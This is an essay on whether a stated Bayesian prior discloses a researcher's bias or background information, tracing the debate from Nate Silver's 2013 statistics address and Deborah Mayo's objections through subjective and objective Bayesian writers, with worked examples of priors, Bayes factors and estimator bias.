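# Does Stating a Prior Probability Disclose a Bias or a Background Assumption?

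## What is a prior probability, and why is there a dispute about what it states?

In Bayesian statistics, researchers assign probabilities to the claims they are studying as well as to their data. A Bayesian who wants to know whether a drug works starts by assigning a probability to the claim "this drug works" and revises it when the trial results come in. The starting figure is called the prior probability, or prior, and the revised figure is called the posterior probability, or posterior. The rule for revising the prior is Bayes' theorem. The mathematics of the theorem is undisputed, but there is disagreement about the prior.

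One dispute is about what a researcher tells the public by stating a prior. Many Bayesians would say the researcher is reporting what seems likely given background information, such as earlier studies, mechanisms and the usual size of such effects. Others recommend priors because stating them makes researchers disclose their biases. Both views ask researchers to be candid about their starting point, but they differ on what a reader should do with the number. Readers have reason to move towards the researcher's view if the prior reflects background information, but to discount it if it reflects a bias.

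### From prior to posterior

Besides the prior, Bayes' theorem takes two likelihoods, a likelihood being how probable the observed data are if a given hypothesis is true. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster whose advocacy of priors sharpened the dispute, gives the formula for general readers in a form that *Notes on Nate Silver's 'The Signal and the Noise'*, one reader's summary of his book, sets out. Let x be the prior, y the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and z their probability if it is false. Then

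posterior = xy / (xy + z(1 − x)).

Suppose a treatment has a prior probability of 0.2 of working. A trial then yields results that had a probability of 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability that the treatment works is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

The same sum is easier to follow in odds, where odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. In that form the theorem is a single multiplication:

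posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival, here 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Only the ratio matters, so likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.01 would give the same result. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 0.6.

A second reader of the same trial starts at 0.5. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 6 to 1 and the posterior is 6/7, about 0.86. A third reader, who thinks the treatment far-fetched and starts at 0.02, ends at about 0.11. All three readers accept the same data and the same Bayes factor, yet the second is now fairly confident that the treatment works and the third still thinks it very unlikely. Their disagreement comes entirely from their priors, which is why it matters so much what a prior is.

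A prior can also cover a range of possible values. LessWrong, a community website about reasoning, illustrates this with a barrel of red and white balls in which each ball had the same fixed but unknown chance of being red. Someone who knows nothing about that chance can spread the prior evenly from 0 to 1. Each red ball drawn then raises the probability that the next will be red. Under Laplace's rule, that probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s red balls in n draws, so six reds in six draws give 7/8. Someone who knew beforehand that the supplier mixes the colours half and half would rightly stay close to 1/2 on the same evidence.

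Nothing in the formula requires a prior to state background information, although the barrel example makes that reading look obvious. Two researchers could both assign the treatment a prior of 0.2, one because about one in five comparable treatments turned out to work, the other because they hold shares in a competitor and hope for a failure. Both would arrive at 0.6. The usual definitions don't separate these cases either. LessWrong describes priors as the beliefs an agent holds before seeing evidence, and *prior belief*, Dix's glossary entry for a statistics textbook, describes the assumptions people hold to be true before an experiment starts. Both definitions allow the belief or assumption to come from a hunch, a wish or a careful review of the literature.

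### Silver's address and Mayo's three queries

Silver became famous for forecasting the American presidential elections of 2008 and 2012 almost without error, and his 2012 book, *The Signal and the Noise*, made the case for Bayesian methods to a wide public. Within months, statisticians were arguing about it. Noahpinion's *Bayesian vs. Frequentist* (2013), a January round-up by an economics blogger, covers sceptics at the *New Yorker*, the statistician Larry Wasserman's view that Silver was really a frequentist, and the disagreement of Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian. (A frequentist judges a statistical method by how often it would err over repeated use, and does not assign probabilities to fixed hypotheses.) Gelman's blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2013), quoted critics who argued that changing the formula would not fix science, because the faults lay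 in how scientists do and evaluate research. This debate was about whether Bayesian methods are better, and not yet about whether stating a prior discloses a bias.

It became one in August 2013, when Silver gave the president's invited address at the American Statistical Association's annual meeting in Montreal. In Amstat News' *JSM 2013* (2013), Marie Davidian, the association's president, put the audience at more than 4,000. Silver spoke about what journalists could learn from statisticians and offered journalists a list of principles.

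The fullest account of Nate Silver's point about priors comes from a critic in the audience, Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science who defends frequentist methods. Her post on the Error Statistics blog, *What did Nate Silver just say?*, is based on what she calls "scribbled notes", and she left before the talk ended. Her seventh item has Silver recommending that "we should be explicit about our biases" and in that sense be Bayesian, followed by her own question mark. As she tells it, Silver argued that journalists see data through their prior conceptions, wishes, goals and interests, and that nobody can expect them to be self-critical enough to notice or expose this. He favoured the Bayesian philosophy because people should disclose their biases. His list combines prior conceptions, which may be well founded, with wishes, which are not evidence.

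There is good testimony that Silver linked priors with bias in his talk, but the claim that he treated them as the same thing rests on two opponents of subjective priors, Mayo and a commenter on her post. Statistics Views' *Nate Silver* (2013), a friendly report of the talk, gives the seventh point as "Know thy priors" and has Silver commending the Bayesian method to journalists, "in particular prior beliefs and bias". This mentions priors and bias together without quite equating them. The commenter, who signs as Norm and also heard the talk, wrote that Silver had barely touched on subjective Bayesianism "aside from calling biases 'priors'". In *Objectivity and Auditing*, a chapter of her book, Mayo (2018) again reports that Silver favoured the Bayesian philosophy because people should be explicit about the biases, wishes and goals that enter their work.

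Mayo answered the recommendation with three queries. She first asked what evidence there is that biased people are able and willing to state their biases. If journalists cannot notice their own spin, as Silver supposes, they cannot report it as his remedy requires. Mayo suspected that people are better at exposing other people's biases than their own. A commenter called Lydia added that people who do know their biases would still face the pressures that kept them from printing the truth, such as an employer who will not publish certain things. Working out their priors might help journalists see what is true without helping the public hear it.

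The next question was whether an admitted bias should be combined with the data at all. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior into the result, so whatever produced the 0.2 in the example also affects the 0.6. Mayo thought that anyone who regards priors as confessions should keep them separate from the data. She wrote that she would be "all for" a confession of bias, but would then need a quite different account of what the data warrant.

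Three days later, in Error Statistics' *11th bullet, multiple choice question, and last thoughts on the JSM* (2013), she recast the complaint as a quiz. If a factor such as bias is known to distort inferences, should an adequate account of inference let it in, give it a formal niche, or take precautions to block it? Her intended answer was to take precautions, and she thought Silver had ended up giving it a formal niche. One commenter, Corey, replied that for some factors the formal niche is itself a way of taking precautions. Mayo conceded this was possible but thought that in practice it might well be better to block the factor. Corey's reply is plausible for a belief about the size of an effect, which a researcher can write down and others can vary, but much less so for a wish to sell a drug.

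Mayo's last question was whether Bayesians themselves see priors as Silver does, as "admissions of prejudice, bias or what have you". She had supposed that subjective Bayesians, who take probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief, use priors to represent background information about the question. Her description is a little too simple, since some of them describe priors simply as opinions. But an opinion about a drug concerns the drug and may come from someone who knows a good deal, so holding one is not an admission of prejudice.

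Norm's experience suggests that many people who use priors attach neither meaning to them. A candidate for a post in his computer science department, with a new doctorate from a leading university, presented a Bayesian analysis, and Norm asked why she had chosen her prior. She was baffled and asked, "Why do you care about the prior?" This is one anecdote from an unsympathetic source. Still, for an analyst like her, a prior is a setting in a procedure, and reporting it would disclose little about what she knew or wanted.

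### Silver's own words

Silver's book supports both readings, though its clearest passage in favour of priors is about background information. In a chapter that Big Sky Ideas' *Prediction and Bayesian testing* (2012) quotes at length, Silver complains that frequentist methods discourage a researcher from considering "the underlying context or plausibility of his hypothesis", which Bayesian methods require as a prior. Silver's examples are papers with statistically significant findings that he considers ridiculous, such as one claiming that toads can predict earthquakes. A reader can doubt this claim from general knowledge of animals and earthquakes, without prejudice, and Silver wants the prior to express that knowledge. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Book Review* (2012), on a publishing-industry blog, treats the same passage as the core of Silver's contrast between the two schools.

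In the same argument, Silver treats bias as distinct from the prior. He writes that frequentists strive for procedures that the researcher's bias cannot contaminate, and that doing so cuts the researcher off from the real world. The prior here is the context that researchers lose when they try too hard to keep bias out.

According to a reader's *Notes on Nate Silver's 'The Signal and the Noise'*, Silver writes near the end of the book that Bayes' theorem requires people to state how likely they believe an event to be before they weigh the evidence, and that it is not acceptable to pretend to have no prior beliefs. In the next sentence, he says that one should work to reduce one's biases, "but to say you have none is a sign that you have many". The passage treats beliefs and biases as though they were interchangeable. But while reducing one's biases is sensible, reducing one's prior beliefs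 would mean throwing information away if those beliefs include what is known about toads.

Elsewhere in *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver (2012) makes the connection looser and easier to defend. He defines objectivity as "seeing beyond our personal biases and prejudices" towards the truth of a problem, and calls it desirable but unattainable in its pure form. He says that forecasters become more objective by recognising the influence of their assumptions and questioning them. On this account, stating a prior helps people examine their own thinking. A person who has to write down 0.2 has to ask why it is not 0.4, and may then find evidence or wishful thinking, though the prior itself need not be either.

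Silver went on using the word both ways. Two months after Montreal he gave journalists a similar list, and Poynter (2013), a site about journalism, reported the relevant item as "Know your priors", with "assumptions" as the gloss. Journalists, on this advice, should test their prior beliefs and be honest when new evidence shows them wrong. The item does not mention bias. Then, in an interview with *New York* magazine around the 2014 relaunch of his website, excerpted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Nighttime Must-Read*, he described newspaper columnists as people with "very strong ideological priors" who are not really evaluating the data as it comes in. Here "prior" means a stubborn prejudice, which is not strictly a Bayesian prior, because data are supposed to revise a Bayesian prior.

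### Three things that people call bias

Much of the argument under Mayo's post arose because people used "bias" to mean a prejudice, the influence of a point of view, or a technical property of estimates.

A prejudice is a leaning towards a conclusion that comes from wishes, interests or habit rather than evidence. It is what people ordinarily mean when they call a journalist biased. A prejudice may push a prior up or down, but it can also affect how someone handles the data. Mayo's example is a researcher who hopes to make money from a drug and so leaves out the bad results or gives them little weight. Such a researcher could state an even-handed prior of 0.5 and still mislead readers, because the prejudice has affected the data. Lydia could not see how an interest would become a probability at all. Should a reporter on Rupert Murdoch's payroll tell readers to discount any statement about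 Murdoch by some fixed amount? The interest is a fact about the reporter, but the prior has to be a probability for a claim about Murdoch.

Christian Hennig, a statistician who commented on the same post, preferred to call what scientists should acknowledge "influences of the subjective point of view" rather than biases. He thought it honourable of Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, to admit that scientific decisions depend on the scientist's standpoint and to try to build this into a theory. But he disliked the idea that the prior is the one correct place for that standpoint. He thought it should show in the aim of the analysis (exploring, explaining or predicting), in the choice of hypotheses to investigate, and in judgements about the limits of a study's design. He had hardly ever seen a case where specifying a prior captured the standpoint's influence properly, and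 the exceptions he allowed were mainly quick decisions based on little data. He also criticised frequentists for too often staying silent about their own subjective decisions.

His list is hard to argue with. Someone who studies whether a treatment shortens hospital stays, but never whether it improves life afterwards, has let a point of view shape the result, and no prior on the length of stay would reveal it. None of this is prejudice, and the choice of question can be perfectly reasonable.

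An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate, and its statistical bias is the difference between its average result over repeated samples and the true value. In a simple case, a researcher makes a single observation x of an unknown quantity θ, and the measurement error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The obvious estimate of θ is x itself, which has no statistical bias because the errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

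If we now add a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and variance 1, we are treating θ as probably within a unit or two of zero. The prior and the observation are equally precise, so Bayes' theorem gives them equal weight, and the posterior mean is x/2, halfway between 0 and x. Over many repetitions the posterior mean averages θ/2, so its statistical bias is θ/2 − θ = −θ/2. If θ is 1, for example, the posterior mean averages 0.5.

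Halving x can introduce statistical bias, but it also halves the random error, which cuts the variance from 1 to 1/4. Statisticians often judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the statistical bias. For x it is always 1. For x/2 it is 1/4 + θ²/4, which is below 1 whenever the true value θ lies within about 1.73 of zero.

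| True value θ | Statistical bias of x/2 | Mean squared error of x/2 | Mean squared error of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.73 | −0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

If values of θ in the field follow the prior, about 92 per cent of them fall in the range where x/2 has a lower mean squared error than x, and the mean squared error of x/2 averaged over all of them is 0.5, half that of x. If the prior is badly off and the true value is 3, x/2 is a much worse estimate than x. Whether the statistically biased estimate is an improvement therefore depends on how accurate the background information is.

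The same algebra shows how prejudice can produce statistical bias. If the prior is centred on some other number m instead of 0, the estimate becomes (x + m)/2, with a statistical bias of (m − θ)/2. A manufacturer who sets m at 3 for a product with no effect will overstate the effect by 1.5 on average. But a careful reviewer of earlier trials who sets m at 0.3 when the true effect is 0.5 also gets a statistically biased estimate, though still a very useful one. Any prior of this kind that is not centred exactly on the truth produces statistical bias, so statistical bias in a Bayesian estimate is not a sign of prejudice.

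A commenter under Cook's *Remove noise, remove signal* (2013), a mathematician's blog post, put "biased" in scare quotes and argued that adding signal, for example from prior information, can give a better estimate of this "biased" kind. In *Is Subjectivist Bayesianism "Biased"?*, Metzger argues that for a subjective Bayesian the correct answer is by definition the one that follows from the prior and the data, so the frequentist estimate, which leaves out the prior, is systematically wrong. This argument will persuade only people who already accept the prior. Metzger, who is not a subjectivist, grants that a better complaint is that a person's probabilities may not match how often things actually happen.

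Corey, a Bayesian, thought the technical meaning of "bias" might explain Silver's way of talking. The mean of a posterior is in general a "biased estimator" in the statistician's sense. Perhaps, Corey suggested, people had heard this and carried the word back into everyday speech, until specifying a prior began to sound like admitting a prejudice. Corey called this "semantic drift". When Mayo asked about it, Corey said that it could be what was going on and that he was at a loss to explain the talk otherwise. Nobody in the exchange identified a case in which the drift had happened.

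Silver's passages give little support to that explanation. He pairs biases with prejudices and with ideology, and where he explains what is wrong with a bias, he describes a problem with human judgement rather than with the long-run average of an estimator. Mayo suggested that the idea came instead from old Bayesian slogans about making one's subjectivity explicit, combined with the logical error that her quiz was meant to expose. Her explanation seems closer to what Silver wrote, though it is also a guess. Although Mayo and Corey were on opposite sides of the Bayesian dispute, both wanted people to stop saying that a prior is a way of recognising one's biases.

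## What do subjective Bayesians say a prior expresses?

Mayo supposed that subjective Bayesians use priors to represent background information, and their writings partly support her. For them, a prior is a person's opinion about a hypothesis, given what the person knows. Bayesians have never agreed on how far that knowledge determines the opinion. If it does so completely, a prior can only state background information; otherwise, the prior also depends on the person and may disclose something about him or her.

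### Opinions and bets

De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, but that the person must take reasonable account of the objective data available, including symmetries, frequencies and analogies. For example, the symmetry of a die is a reason to give each face 1/6, the record of comparable treatments is a reason to give a new one 0.2, and the new treatment's resemblance to a drug that failed is a reason to go lower. Background information therefore goes into any probability that a reasonable person forms. But De Finetti thought that these data yield a probability only once somebody judges how much each item matters, and that analysts who leave out their opinions get results that are more erratic and no more objective.

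He also denied that a prior is a special kind of probability. A prior and a posterior are both a person's degrees of belief, and they differ only in when the person holds them and so in what the person knows. The 0.6 from the trial in the earlier example would serve as the prior for a second trial. If stating a prior always disclosed a bias, stating that 0.6 would too, even though it rests largely on a trial whose results everyone accepts.

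De Finetti's account did not cover many published analyses. He complained about researchers who use Bayesian techniques with standard priors instead of somebody's true opinion, and he considered such work no more trustworthy than any other statistical device. The job candidate who could not see why anyone would care about her prior seems to have been using a standard prior in this way.

In a 1959 London lecture, which appeared in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the American statistician Leonard Savage defined a person's subjective probability for an event by the odds that the person would barely be willing to offer on it. Someone who would just about risk £1 to win £4 on a treatment working gives it odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2. Savage admitted that the concept suffers from vagueness and "temptation to dishonesty". It is hard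 to fix the odds that a particular keg of nails meets an industrial standard, and harder still to say honestly what one would have bet once the answer is known. He still claimed that subjective probability makes statistics less subjective. Statisticians already rely on judgement when they choose an experiment and a method of analysis, and he argued that the theory leaves those judgements much less free than they seem.

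Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, built his philosophy of statistics on the idea. Mayo's post *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* prints extracts from his 2000 paper, which argues that statistics is the study of uncertainty, that probability should measure uncertainty, and that probabilities are personal. Lindley denied that a prior can be right or wrong, but he made every probability conditional on what the person knows at the time. A prior of Lindley's kind therefore always expresses how likely something is given that knowledge.

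### What coherence rules out

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is about bets. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.6 to the treatment working and also 0.6 to its not working. She then regards 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the treatment works, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells her both for £1.20, exactly one ticket pays out, and she loses 20p whether or not the treatment works. If her probabilities were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80p and collect £1. She avoids a certain loss only if the two probabilities add up to 1.

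Similar combinations of bets guarantee a loss for people who break the other rules, including anyone who announces beforehand a way of using the data that differs from Bayes' theorem. Lindley called the incoherent person "a perpetual money-making machine" for opponents, a phrase that de Finetti quoted.

Coherence only requires one person's probabilities to fit together, so it doesn't determine the prior. The three readers who began at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.02 were all coherent, as long as they assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.98 to the treatment failing. The researcher who reached 0.2 because he held shares in a competitor was coherent too, since his motive gives a bookmaker no sure way to win money from him.

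De Finetti had a further argument for having some prior, which he took from the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and Abraham Wald. A rule for making decisions is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Wald showed, roughly, that the admissible rules are the ones a Bayesian with some prior would use. A researcher who uses an admissible rule therefore acts as if she had a prior, even if she refuses to state one. Cornfield conceded that the result does not indicate which prior anyone should have.

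### Same information, different priors

The prior probability of a hypothesis H, given background information K, is P(H given K). Subjective Bayesians add that this probability is always a particular person's.

Suppose Ann and Ben have read the same file on the treatment, and it shows that one in five comparable treatments worked. Ann puts P(H given K) at 0.2. Ben puts it at 0.35 because he thinks the treatment's mechanism looks more like those of the successes. Since they read the same file, the difference must come from Ann and Ben.

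Joseph Kadane, a statistician and leading subjective Bayesian, accepts such differences. On the first page of his textbook, quoted in the LessWrong post *Free stats textbook principles of uncertainty*, he tells readers that their answers are theirs alone and need not match those of someone else with the same information. De Finetti and Savage took the same view, though both expected opinions to converge as evidence accumulated.

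The effect of a difference in priors can be calculated. Goldstein's *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* compares two experiments with the same result. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she is right about nine cups out of ten. Harry says he has extrasensory perception (ESP), and he correctly calls nine coin flips out of ten. Goldstein leaves out the arithmetic, which is as follows. Someone who is guessing gets exactly nine right with probability 10/1,024, or about 0.01. Someone with a 90 per cent chance on each try does so with probability 0.39. The Bayes factor is therefore about 40 for both Joan and Harry. A reader who gave Joan an even chance beforehand should now give her about 0.98, while a reader who gave Harry one chance in a million should now give him about one in 25,000.

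Goldstein used to teach with this pair of examples, thinking it obvious that Harry had no such power, until he realised that some of his students found it reasonable that he might. His solution is to split the prior into the probabilities of three things: that anyone has ESP, that Harry has it if anyone does, and that the experiment was flawed or Harry cheated. Two people who disagree about Harry can then see which of these probabilities they disagree about. One of them may believe in ESP, or may just trust the coin more.

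In his reply to critics, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) was stricter still. He wrote that someone making a decision may take an expert's word, but "a scientist cannot simply claim to be correct". Scientists with limited data therefore have to justify their prior and show how far beliefs vary across the scientific community. By this standard, Ben may keep his 0.35 if he can explain what he sees in the mechanism. But the demand for reasons comes from Goldstein's view of science, not from coherence, so a subjectivist who asked only for coherence would have no objection to the man with the shares.

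Large differences between experts need not reflect well-founded judgement either. James Berger, an American statistician who favours objective methods, describes an attempt to collect experts' priors in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004). The study, on the fuel economy of cars, had about 3,000 unknown quantities. Some had effectively no data, so the team interviewed engineers who knew statistics. The engineers' priors virtually never overlapped. They were far too sure of their own figures, which Berger lists among the usual mistakes of elicitation. The engineers presumably shared much background information, so a reader who saw only one engineer's priors would have mistaken much overconfidence for knowledge about cars.

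### The view that nothing should be left over

Edwin Jaynes, an American physicist, thought that Ann and Ben could not both be reasoning correctly if they had the same information. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, treats probabilities as logical inferences about individual cases and includes the prior information in his formulas as a condition, written I. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, quote his rule that an ideal reasoning robot must assign the same plausibilities in two problems if its state of knowledge is the same in both. The philosopher Jon Williamson applies the rule to people: two agents with the same background knowledge must adopt the same probabilities. If this is right, a properly formed prior expresses only background information.

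Jaynes used the principle of maximum entropy to get from K to a number. The principle is to choose, among all the probability distributions that fit K, the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain the distribution leaves its user. Everyone who applies it to the same K gets the same probabilities. If K is only that the average roll of a die is 3.5, each face gets a probability of 1/6. If K is that the average is 4.5, the probabilities rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

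Background information is rarely an exact average, however. Williamson takes an example from Jakob Bernoulli in which three ships leave port and one is reported sunk. With no other information, we give each ship a probability of 1/3 of being the one that sank. If we then remember that one of them was old and in bad repair, we should raise its probability, but what we remember doesn't determine by how much.

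John Maynard Keynes raised a similar difficulty about his own letters. A stranger could use Post Office statistics to work out the probability that Keynes would post a letter unstamped, but those figures had hardly any bearing for Keynes, who knew his own habits. Williamson answers that he knows he is more absent-minded than average, so his own probability of posting a letter unstamped lies between the Post Office average and 1. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan reply that a range is not a unique number, and that its endpoints could vary from person to person.

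Many objective Bayesians have a more modest aim. Berger thinks a completely coherent objective method is unattainable, and looks for good standard priors for particular kinds of problem. Such a prior is meant to reflect a lack of information, so it leaves out whatever the researcher knows about the quantity in question. Even then, someone has to judge which formal rule to use. Berger (2025) says the best-known rule, due to Harold Jeffreys, is great for a single unknown but bad for many. In one of his examples, a researcher measures each of many objects twice to estimate the measurement variance. As the number of objects grows, the posterior from Jeffreys's rule converges on half the true variance.

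### Can two people have the same information?

Bandyopadhyay and Brittan's more basic objection to Jaynes and Williamson is that nobody has defined "the same background information" without begging the question. They consider researchers who must choose between a straight line, a parabola and a cubic curve to fit some data. Two of them agree that simpler curves deserve higher priors. One gives the three curves 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, leaving the rest for more complicated curves. The other uses a formula that gives about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09.

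If their shared information is that simpler curves deserve more prior probability, they have the same K and different priors, and the rule "same knowledge, same prior" fails. An objective Bayesian could say that the exact formula is part of K, so these two never had the same K. People who share K will then always agree, but only because K already contains the prior.

This seems right. A defender of Jaynes could make K include everything a person has ever learnt, but then no two people would share K, and the rule would never apply to two real scientists.

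The argument is awkward for subjective Bayesians too. If nobody can say exactly when two people have the same information, nobody can say exactly how much of Ben's 0.35 comes from his information and how much from Ben himself. His feeling for mechanisms may come from twenty years in a laboratory, which would be background information he cannot easily write down, or from having trained under the drug's inventor, which could bias him. Ben may not know which. In practice, then, K can only be what Ben has written down for others to check.

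Background information also changes during a study, so a stated prior needs a date as well as a list of sources. Goldstein points out that the betting argument applies to the probabilities a person states now, including those conditional on future data. It does not prove that the person must still hold them once the data arrive, because by then they may have read more or thought harder. Goldstein could not remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that strictly followed the formal rule for updating.

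### Declaring a standpoint

Hennig, who had doubted under Mayo's post that the prior is the right place for a scientist's standpoint, developed his view with Gelman, a Bayesian, in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015). They want to replace the words "objective" and "subjective" with lists of virtues, one of which is honest acknowledgement of the researcher's position, goals and experiences. They say that priors make the researcher's prior point of view transparent, but they do not accept belief as a sufficient reason for a choice. A researcher who sets an adjustable number in the analysis to 2.5 should explain how this serves the aims of the research, not merely report believing in 2.5.

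They also list seven kinds of outside information that go into an analysis, such as which variables to adjust for and how to treat extreme observations. Only one of the seven, numerical information about particular quantities in the model, is traditionally called prior information. A researcher's standpoint can therefore affect many parts of an analysis that the prior does not cover. The philosopher of science Jan Sprenger welcomed their approach, arguing in *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"* (2017) that openness about subjective assumptions makes it easier for scientists to criticise one another.

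Feminist theory of science offers a stronger reason for declaring a standpoint. In *Situated Bayes*, Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025) connect subjective priors with "situated knowledge", the idea, associated with Donna Haraway, that every claim to knowledge comes from somebody with a particular location, training and position in society. On this account, the "view from nowhere" is an illusion that tends to present one group's outlook as universal, and people are more objective when they say where they stand and take responsibility for it. Ben would then have no reason to apologise for his 0.35, and Ann's 0.2 would depend just as much on her position.

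Schindler and colleagues call their project experimental and see the tension in it, since Bayes' theorem is an abstract method that applies across settings regardless of who uses it. A standpoint is also no easier to turn into a probability than the interests of Murdoch's reporter were. Readers cannot infer from the number 0.35 where Ben trained or who pays him, so if his standpoint is worth declaring, he has to declare it in words.

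### Persuasion and coercion

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published papers by Berger and Goldstein with comments from other statisticians. Berger accepted that no statistical analysis is truly objective, because it involves many personal choices, and that choices such as how to build the model usually affect the answer more than the prior does. In *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, Fienberg (2006) argued that the likelihood is subjective too.

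Berger nevertheless wanted to keep the word "objective" for priors that reflect a lack of subjective information. He argued that scientists come to statistics for objective validation, and that other names, such as "default" and "reference", would not carry the same weight with outsiders. He also argued that in a drug trial, most of the scientists whose opinions would go into a subjective prior work for the manufacturer, so regulators prefer a method that leaves those opinions out. Like Silver, Berger expected that personal priors might reflect their holders' interests, but he concluded that regulators do better to exclude such priors than to have them disclosed.

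Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, thought the label "objective" did harm. If he admits that his model is personal, he wrote, "I must persuade you of the reasonableness of my assumptions", or you will stop reading. To claim objectivity is "to try to coerce you into consenting" without giving reasons. He added that the formal rules for choosing objective priors contradict one another, and wondered whether Berger's recommended priors rested on any principle beyond their advocates' preferences.

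Goldstein agreed that the word "objective" misleads, because most people take an objective conclusion to be one that any reasonable person would have to accept. He suggested "formal Bayes" as a more honest name. As a warning, his paper described a British trial that ended with a mother's wrongful imprisonment for murder. Roy Meadow, a professor of medicine, had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of a single death, about one in 8,500, which is legitimate only if the deaths are independent. Meadow later said he had been quoting the statistics and had not pretended to be a statistician. Goldstein feared that an "objective" prior inside a more elaborate model could hide the same kind of error much better.

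Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, called Kadane's point about persuasion "certainly right in the abstract" but explained why it often fails in practice. Good elicitation takes long discussions between statistician and expert, which a published paper can almost never convey. Most subjective analyses give only a cursory account of where their priors came from, so readers can inspect the priors but have to trust that they were chosen soundly. Berger also accused some self-described subjectivists of using vague priors that specialists know to be terrible and invoking subjectivism to deflect criticism.

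These are serious objections to the way people practise subjective statistics, especially for large problems. Berger reported that in his own work on computer models he treated about fifteen unknowns objectively for every one he treated subjectively. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) goes further, using seven examples to argue that an honest subjective Bayesian will fail in problems with very many unknowns, where good frequentist methods exist. But Berger did not dispute that authors who use personal priors owe their readers reasons. He complained that they seldom give any, and a prior stated without reasons is no more useful to readers as background information than an admission of bias would be.

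Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, took a position between the two. He regarded subjectivism as the proper foundation but was content to use default priors, because he was reluctant to report a posterior unless the data outweighed every relevant prior. He also observed that eliciting a scientist's prior makes sense only if the scientist's opinion is worth knowing and can be obtained with reasonable accuracy.

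In February 2026, Gelman's post *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty* mentioned a new paper Kadane had sent him on subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics, and printed Kadane's objection to the value that Gelman and Hennig place on consensus. Kadane's example was a study of whether Atlantic hurricanes had become more frequent over 150 years. Early records came only from landfalls and ships, while satellites now detect every storm, so he and his colleagues had to model the chance of detecting a storm in each period. Seemingly innocuous changes to the prior on one quantity made the estimated frequency rise, stay constant or fall. Gelman suggested that people could at least agree that nobody knows. Kadane replied that this could hide real differences of opinion, and that people should state their opinions clearly, each "along with the rationale".

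Some lawyers and forensic scientists face the same choice when a court has no frequencies from which to derive a prior. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, follow de Finetti in arguing that this obstacle can be overcome, and they make the argument as part of a case for transparent trials. Berger's impression was that American law lets expert witnesses present Bayes factors but not the probability of guilt, which would keep their priors out of court.

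### Background assumption or disclosure?

The subjective account strongly supports reading a prior as a background assumption when the person can say how the prior depends on the background information K. Ann's 0.2 comes from the record of comparable treatments, and if half of them had worked, she would start near 0.5. A reader can ask anyone who states a prior how it would change if K were different. Someone whose 0.2 comes from a shareholding will find this hard to answer, because the number was not based on the record.

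The account supports Silver's idea that people should put their wishes and interests into priors much less. A wish is not a degree of belief, and Savage's bets separate the two. The man with shares in a competitor hopes the treatment will fail, but he might still bet on its success if the odds were good. In that case his prior is high, and if he stated it honestly, readers would learn nothing about his shares.

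His hopes may also have lowered his real opinion without his noticing. If so, Mayo's first query applies to him, because his honest 0.2 would contain a prejudice he could not report. He could still report his shareholding.

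## Can a stated prior be mistaken, or only insincere?

The man with the shares could honestly report his 0.2 and still be badly wrong about the treatment. Whether anyone could show that he was wrong depends on what he meant by the number. If he was disclosing that he leans against the treatment, his statement is false only if he misreports his leaning. A colleague who tells him that half of all comparable treatments worked gives him a reason to reconsider, but doesn't show that he misreported it. If he was instead stating an assumption that about one in five treatments like this one work, the colleague's figures conflict with that assumption, and he has to withdraw the 0.2, dispute the figures or explain why this treatment is less promising than the others.

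One way to tell the two readings apart is to ask whether a critic who accepts that the speaker is sincere could still show that the prior is mistaken. Ann took her 0.2 from the record of comparable treatments. If she misread the record and only one in ten worked, a critic can show that her prior is mistaken without doubting her honesty.

It is harder to say whether a subjective Bayesian's prior can be mistaken. A degree of belief is a fact about a person, so stating one seems to disclose something about the speaker. But the belief is about the treatment, and people often hold sincere but false beliefs about treatments. It is still hard to show that Ann's prior is mistaken, because a single outcome cannot refute a probability of 0.2. If the treatment works, she can truthfully say that she had allowed for that.

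### Coherence, not right or wrong

Lindley denied that a prior can be right or wrong. In a 1976 paper that Mayo quotes in her post *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015), he wrote that when people asked how he knew he had the right prior, he replied that he did not know what "right" meant in this context, because Bayesian theory "is about coherence, not about right or wrong".

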